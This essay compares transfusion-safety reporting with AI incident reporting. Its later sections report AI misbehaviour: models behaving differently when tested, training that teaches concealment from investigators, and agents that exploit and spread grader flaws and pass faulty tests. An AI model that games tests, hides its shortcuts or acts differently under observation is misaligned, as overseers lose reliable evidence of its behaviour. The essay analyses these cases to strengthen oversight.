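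This comparison is not entirely fair to hospitals. A supplier can remove or avoid white cells, bacteria and antibodies in the bag, but no change to the bag can stop a doctor from ordering two units for a patient who needs one. The fall in deaths from mismatched blood also suggests that changes in hospitals can save lives. But that fall is harder to attribute to one measure, and it has not continued in the same way as the fall in bacterial infections.

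Safety specialists use a "hierarchy of interventions" to rank remedies by how little they depend on people's memory and attention. From strongest to weakest, with illustrative examples, the levels are:

| Level | Example in transfusion |
|---|---|
| Forcing functions | A refrigerator that unlocks only for the right patient's unit |
| Automation | A scanner that compares the wristband with the bag |
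| Simplification and standardisation | One label format in every hospital |
| Reminders, checklists and double checks | A list to complete at the bedside |
| Rules and policies | A written procedure for identifying patients |
| Education and training | A course on taking blood samples |

The ranking is a rule of thumb. A badly designed machine can do more harm than a good checklist, and staff still need training to use the machine. But a locked refrigerator works the same way at any hour, while training has to be repeated for new staff and may fail on a busy night.

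In 2025 SHOT began asking hospitals what they had done after each error. The hospitals listed 4,878 actions, and Milser and Watt report that 2,211 (45%) were education and training. Reminders, checklists, rules and policies made up another 1,782 (37%). Only 885 (18%) were in the three strongest levels. These figures don't measure whether the actions worked. A ward manager can arrange a course within a week but may have no budget for a new computer system, so easy remedies would be the most common even if everyone knew they were weak.

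One overload death shows how a checklist can fail even when staff complete it. A 64 kg patient with heart failure had a haemoglobin level of 80 g/L, above the usual transfusion threshold of 70. The request used a code for patients with acute heart problems, which allows a higher threshold, although there was no evidence of an acute problem. Staff completed the risk assessment, which identified the danger, but they still gave two units and took no specific precautions. Haemoglobin rose to 117 g/L, above the target range of 70 to 90, and the patient's lungs filled with fluid.

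Hospitals often do not recognise this mistake even afterwards. Grey and Firth found unnecessary or excessive transfusion in 47% of the overload cases, while the hospitals had judged 86% of the transfusions justified. More training will not help much if the people who investigate the cases share the misunderstanding. A stronger remedy would be a computer system that blocked a second unit until somebody entered the patient's weight and a new haemoglobin result, provided doctors could override it when a patient was bleeding.

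### Does electronic identification work?

Electronic patient identification is the main attempt to prevent mix-ups with a measure higher up the hierarchy. Staff scan the patient's wristband before taking a sample or starting a transfusion, and the system compares it with the sample label or the blood bag.

The evidence mostly favours electronic identification systems. Kaufman, Dinh and colleagues, in *Electronic patient identification for sample labeling reduces wrong blood in tube errors*, compared manual with electronic identification and concluded that electronic identification reduced these errors. Murphy, Addison and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic identification systems reduced the number of wrong components transfused*, combined a survey of British hospitals with those hospitals' reports to SHOT and reached a similar conclusion about blood given to the wrong patient. They note that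 most earlier studies came from single centres. Hospitals that buy such systems may also be better run or better funded, so comparing hospitals can exaggerate the benefit.

*Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* is a before-and-after study that included an emergency department where barcodes were introduced in August 2007. Identification errors there, in laboratory samples of all kinds, fell from 64 in the year before to 14 in the year after, or from about 1 in 6,600 samples to 1 in 30,000. Chance cannot plausibly explain a fall that large, though some other change in the department might. In the outpatient clinic, errors fell from 18 to 11 after it adopted a different electronic system, a drop that could easily be chance.

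A small English audit, however, found more mislabelled samples at the sites that used electronic systems. One reason for the mixed results is that staff can work around the technology. IVTeam's *wrong blood in tube error* summarises an international case series in which 43 errors involved staff not using an available electronic check or using it wrongly.

*Near Miss* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, 2026) describes how a blood sample can be labelled with the wrong patient's details. A doctor took a sample and handed it to a temporary doctor (locum) to label. The locum had no access to the label printer and passed the tube to a nurse. The nurse was uneasy about labelling someone else's sample but did not feel confident enough to object, and knew that the patient's operation might be cancelled if there was a delay. The laboratory discovered from an earlier record that the tube contained another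 patient's blood. The printer would have been a real forcing function if it had printed a label only for the person who had just scanned the patient, and if every doctor had been able to use it.

Uptake is also low. In a 2021 survey cited by the College, 57 of 97 respondents had an electronic system for managing blood, and only 17 of those systems covered the whole process from the patient's sample to the transfusion. Québec instead created one shared database of patients' transfusion histories. Laboratory staff still had to consult it, but it can reveal a mismatch even if a patient is new to the hospital. Between 2000 and 2005, the province's rate of ABO-incompatible transfusions fell from 4.37 to 0.94 per 100,000 units of red cells.

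### Standards that SHOT cannot enforce

SHOT has made recommendations every year since its first report, but hospitals often do not carry them out. In July 2025 it published a permanent set of Transfusion Safety Standards. They cover eight areas: transfusion safety, information technology and equipment, support for staff to work safely, education and training, safety culture, patients as safety partners, haemovigilance and risk management, and governance. Each hospital can compare its practice with the standards, list the gaps and plan how to close them.

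SHOT has no power to make hospitals do this, and the government has provided no dedicated funding. Narayan also acknowledges that hospitals may treat the standards as another checklist. The four nations have moved at different speeds:

- Scotland told each health board to put an executive director in charge and submit an assessment by 20 February 2026.
- Wales told its boards in October 2025 to assess their gaps and act on them.
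- Northern Ireland endorsed the standards in November 2025 and has begun a regional assessment.
- In England, NHS organisations are at varying stages of their own assessments.

The Infected Blood Inquiry recommended that every NHS organisation have a way to implement SHOT's recommendations and monitor whether it has done so. A working group is due to complete a governance framework by the end of 2026, but Narayan asks how anyone will ensure that every hospital follows it. An assessment on paper would not be enough. The evidence for filtration and platelet testing is strong because people kept counting the harm for years after those changes.

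### Changing a model for every user

An AI developer that runs its own model can, like a blood service, make one change that reaches every customer. Some of these changes are forcing functions, which make an error impossible and are as easy to understand as a filter. When Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, the model could not send another false tip to the police by that route, however it behaved.

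Retraining a model reaches as many users as a product change, but its reliability is closer to that of a training course. A filter removes white cells by a physical process, and a laboratory can count how many remain in the bag. In retraining, a developer rewards or penalises behaviour in a limited set of examples, and the model's behaviour may change too narrowly or in a way that nobody intended. Google's accidental penalty for talk of shortcuts and the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users both had unintended effects.

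Instructions to a model are even weaker. In Anthropic's replays of one break-in, a reminder to stay within the task lost much of its effect within a few steps. Responding to an incident by adding a sentence to the model's instructions is much like putting up a poster in a hospital.

Releasing a change to all users at once exposes all of them to any mistakes in it. Developers can limit this by first comparing the new version with the old one on a small, random share of users. The blood services had no such comparison when they switched to plasma from male donors, so the evidence for that policy relies on comparing the periods before and after the switch.

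Some fixes will still depend on thousands of people. A developer can advise customers not to let an agent delete files without approval, but each customer may have to change its own settings. If the developer instead requires approval unless a customer deliberately turns it off, most customers will be safer without doing anything.

### Who would check the fix

After an AI incident, somebody has to confirm that the developer made the promised fix and then that the fix worked. The first job suits a regulator with inspection powers like those the MHRA has over blood laboratories. The EU's AI Office could use its right of access to the most capable models to compare a developer's account of a fix with the actual system. GovAI has proposed that someone verify fixes, but no rule yet requires a check after every serious incident.

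The second job needs technical skill, and the developer should not do it alone. An outside evaluator such as METR could replay the incident with the new version and then try variations the developer has not seen, because a model trained on one incident may avoid only that exact situation. By the rule of three, 300 independent replays without a repeat would put the failure rate in those conditions below about 1%. That is not nearly low enough for a catastrophic failure. The evaluator should also rerun earlier incidents, in case the repair brought back an old fault, and test whether the model has just become better at hiding the behaviour.

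Even a thorough test cannot cover everything that users will ask a model to do, so a body like SHOT would have to keep counting similar incidents across developers after the repair, using a stable definition and a measure of how much the models were used. The developer would need to report each new version's release date so that analysts could compare incident rates before and after. If the rate did not fall, the regulator could reopen the case and require a stronger remedy, such as removing the agent's access to a tool instead of retraining it again.

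## Where AI systems differ from blood

Unlike bacteria in platelets, an AI model can behave differently because it is being tested. A reporting scheme copied from transfusion could therefore record an improvement that occurs only in tests.

### Behaviour under test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rates this risk as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low". Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe fault affecting all their behaviour. It also admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

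Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version, which they had read, led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly quick and used only that version, so it can show gaps in the argument but not whether a hidden fault exists.

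Doubt about detection matters because a clean result is weaker evidence when tests miss more faults. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault before any testing. If the tests would expose such a fault 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would expose it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%. A blood service can measure its test's sensitivity by adding known bacteria to a spare unit. A developer can similarly stage temptations for a model, but the model may recognise the staging and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

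Training can make concealment more likely. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Google's accidental penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often but did not make it take fewer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research in which models also learned concealment when developers penalised only their actions, and then used it on new tasks. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report disclosed that some training had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. That reasoning may now be a less reliable guide to what the models are doing.

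A reporting scheme would need to count test incidents separately from incidents in ordinary use. For each incident, it should record how someone discovered it and what evidence supports it besides the model's own account. A fall in test incidents should count as progress only if random checks of ordinary use show a similar fall. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at release.

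The Infected Blood Inquiry concluded that the government and the health service had hidden much of the truth about infections, partly to save face and money. But officials could not change which virus a patient carried. A model that acts on the outside world leaves similar evidence. The State Department had the visa forms, and the Philadelphia police had the false tip. Independent records should therefore work about as well against a model's concealment of its actions as against an institution's. They cannot reveal a fault that has not yet affected what the model does.

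### One fault in many copies

Transfusion errors are mostly independent of each other. If a porter in one hospital collects the wrong bag, porters elsewhere are no more likely to make the same mistake that day. Copies of one AI model share its faults, so the same trigger can make many of them fail together.

Suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent each do one task a day and that, on average, one task in 1,000 fails. The failures could be independent, or they could come from a shared fault that makes every copy fail on one day in 1,000:

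| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Typical worst day in ten years | About 6 failures | 1,000 failures |
| Chance of a year without failures | Practically none | 69% |

If the failures were independent, ten or more would occur on the same day about once in 25,000 years. The average is the same in both columns, so it does not show the risk of everything failing on the same day.

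A clean record can mislead in the same way. After a year without failures, someone who treated the 365,000 tasks as independent would use the rule of three to put the failure rate below about 1 in 120,000, although the true rate in the example is 1 in 1,000. Copies that fail together provide only one independent trial per day, so the correct limit is about 1 in 120.

Real systems fall somewhere between the two columns, because copies do different work and may not all meet the trigger. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models all happened in tests from one partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. Safeguards can have shared faults too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests.

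Blood services have also dealt with harm from shared sources. Manufacturers made clotting medicines from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. Averages from the years before HIV would not have predicted the infections that followed. Blood services learned to trace such sources, and AI developers can do the same if incident reports identify the model version, tool or test environment that several incidents share.

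The worst case needs a separate estimate because a popular model has far more users than any donor has recipients. A developer could multiply the number of copies exposed to a fault by the rate at which each takes consequential actions and by the time needed to stop them. If 10,000 copies each took five such actions an hour and the developer needed two hours to switch them off, up to 100,000 actions could go wrong. Reporting this figure alongside the average would show how much a faster shutdown would help.

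### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader and shared it through the group's common library. Within 27 minutes, the group had exploited the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved.

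Something similar can happen outside an experiment. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before the attack on Hugging Face. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) argues from this and two other cases that groups of individually safe agents are often unsafe.

Vaid tested how cheating spreads in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each before it began. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which any correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade code that catered to particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, usually labelled "accepted"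 or "rejected". The main results come from several experiments:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |

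The rise in cheating from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of the teammate's example, because agents in those teams also read that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. That sentence alone led 44% of single agents to cheat. The effect was still large when Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96%, and in two other OpenAI models the share rose from 9% to 86% and from 17% to 58%.

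The 94% figure is a poor estimate for agents in general, because fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Other models might give very different figures. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments are still good evidence that a failure can spread to agents that see it.

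The acceptance label probably worked partly as permission, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But a cheat also shows other agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied it even after the reviewer had rejected it. Telling hospital staff about an error normally makes a repeat less likely, but an AI scheme that described errors could make repeats more likely if agents could read the descriptions while they worked.

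A developer should therefore remove a detected cheat from any record that agents share, although nobody has yet tested whether this stops the spread. It should also list the agents that had read the record, as a blood service lists the recipients of an infected donation. Restarting those agents may help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% of those that had not. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated in 39% of cases.

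Honest agents can act as reporters. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated, but one warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12 and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted a cheat. In another experiment, 82% of warned agents still cheated when the cheat was labelled "accepted", compared with 20% when it had no label. Warnings sent through an internal channel would therefore need to reach the team before the automatic check approves the work.

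Bad habits also spread among hospital staff, as when intensive care nurses kept spare wristbands at the desk. Repairing a faulty grader is much like fixing the equipment that made that shortcut attractive. But bad habits can spread much faster among AI agents. California's 15-day reporting limit is 800 times as long as the 27 minutes in the DeepMind experiment. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* makes the general point that present institutions assume oversight at human speed will be enough. Reports can help prevent the next outbreak, but stopping one in progress requires an automatic control that cuts the agents off from one another.

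### Reports that help attackers

A detailed public account of how an AI model got past its safeguards could help someone who wants to cause harm, whereas an account of a porter who took the wrong bag of blood would not. Anderson's three cases include a hacking group that used AI agents in a campaign and evaded safeguards. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

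Deliberate attacks also make incident rates harder to interpret. Incidents per task could double because more criminals attacked a model, even if its safeguards had not changed. After a repair, attackers may look for another weakness, whereas skin bacteria did not adapt when blood services began diverting the first 20 ml of each donation. If a repaired model resists the old attack, that is therefore weak evidence that it can resist the next one. A scheme should count attacks separately from accidents and track what share of known attempts succeeded.

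Blood safety offers little guidance on reporting attacks on AI systems, and Wei and Heim exclude such attacks from their study of reporting in nine American industries. A reporting scheme could produce two versions of each report. Investigators and the developers who need to fix the same weakness would get the technical details, while the public would get the type of failure, the damage, the organisational causes and the remedy.

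If each report has a full version and a public one, a company could remove embarrassing material from the public version and claim it did so for security. An outside reader with access to both can guard against this. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, so METR could compare it with the public version and comment on the redactions. A reporting scheme could give an independent body that job permanently.

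Many technical details could be published once developers had fixed the weakness. For open-weight models, publication would still be unsafe because old copies without the fix remain in use. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The technical details of such an attack may need to stay restricted indefinitely.

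SHOT's practice of describing cases in its reports carries over best to accidents. For example, knowing about the gaps in instructions and log searches behind the false tip to the Philadelphia police helps other developers but gives a criminal little help. Most of what a transfusion nurse learns from a SHOT case is about workload, equipment and missing checks, and AI developers could publish that kind of information freely.

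### Harms that nobody notices

Nurses measure a patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure before a transfusion, about 15 minutes after it starts and at the end, so someone is looking for harm when many reactions begin. People affected by an AI system may not know that it harmed them, or even that anyone used one.

Suppose an employer would normally interview 10% of 100,000 job applicants from one group, but a fault in an AI screening tool lowers the share to 9%. As a result, 1,000 people lose an interview, but none of the 91,000 rejected applicants can tell whether they are among them. Each individual complaint would rate at most "possible" on SHOT's imputability scale, although the harm to the group is certain.

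Waiting for reports would not uncover this fault, but the employer could find it by randomly assigning applicants to the tool or to a working alternative and comparing the results. It would need about 13,500 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small firm would never have that many, so somebody would have to combine data from many customers of the same tool.

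Sidhu and colleagues note that providers and the organisations that use their systems may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects. These incidents are then discovered only if the people affected report them. Signs of trouble may also be scattered among cloud companies, partners and developers who have built products on the model, so no single organisation sees them all.

Wei and Heim found a useful precedent in the reporting of pesticide incidents, which can harm farm workers as well as distant consumers. In the United States, workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals all submit reports, and several levels of government share the data. An AI scheme could accept reports from an equally wide range of people, using a short form for the public and a technical one for companies. This would help with harms that somebody recognises, such as dangerous advice,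 but not with those that go unnoticed, such as the missing interviews.

Harm from transfusion can also go unnoticed, so the contrast with AI is smaller than it seems. Staff watch patients at the bedside for hours, but hepatitis C can do its damage over decades. Staff also fail to report many reactions in patients who are still in hospital, and it took active searches to find unreported cases of circulatory overload and the link between vCJD and blood. AI developers need such searches too. Their main disadvantage is that there may be no list of the people an AI system affected, whereas a hospital should have a list of everyone who received blood.

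### Developers in competition

Unlike an NHS hospital, which does not lose patients to a rival for reporting more transfusion errors, an AI developer that discloses an incident may lose customers or investors. Competitors may also learn something about its technology from its account of the failure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much confidentiality can restrict publication. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew how much they had to take on trust.

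Incident reports may need fewer redactions than that assessment, which concerned how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, a particularly valuable secret. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing, even though the review was critical. A reporting scheme should still take decisions about redaction away from the company, or at least require it to justify each redaction to someone who has read the full text.

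Competition also penalises companies that look hardest for problems. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents a year. One searches its logs thoroughly and reports eight, while the other barely looks and reports two. A customer who compared the totals would choose the careless company. To prevent this, a scheme could require every developer to make the same minimum searches and publish how much it searched. Matias and Zhang believe that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

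Amodei takes a more favourable view of competition, arguing that a leading company can show how to build AI responsibly and so start a "race to the top". As examples of sacrifices a company can make, he cites Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its strong biological safeguards. His critic Nathan Calvin points out that the company has also dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Both accounts can be accurate, and together they are a good reason not to let a reporting scheme depend on one company's willingness to make sacrifices that its rivals avoid.

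Commercial suppliers have long been part of blood safety, including American companies that sold Britain contaminated clotting medicines made from paid donors' plasma. Governments later imposed common rules on donor screening, tracing and reporting, even though suppliers competed with each other. Competing AI developers can also give information to a third party. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from agents they use internally.

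The pilot relied on the companies' consent, and any of them could decline the next one. A hospital that buys a clotting medicine can report a harmful batch even if the manufacturer doesn't want it to, because the patient is in the hospital's care. Customers who run AI agents could likewise report the failures they can see. But if a company uses a model only internally, outsiders may have nothing to report until the model reaches someone else's systems, so a law would have to give an inspector access before then.
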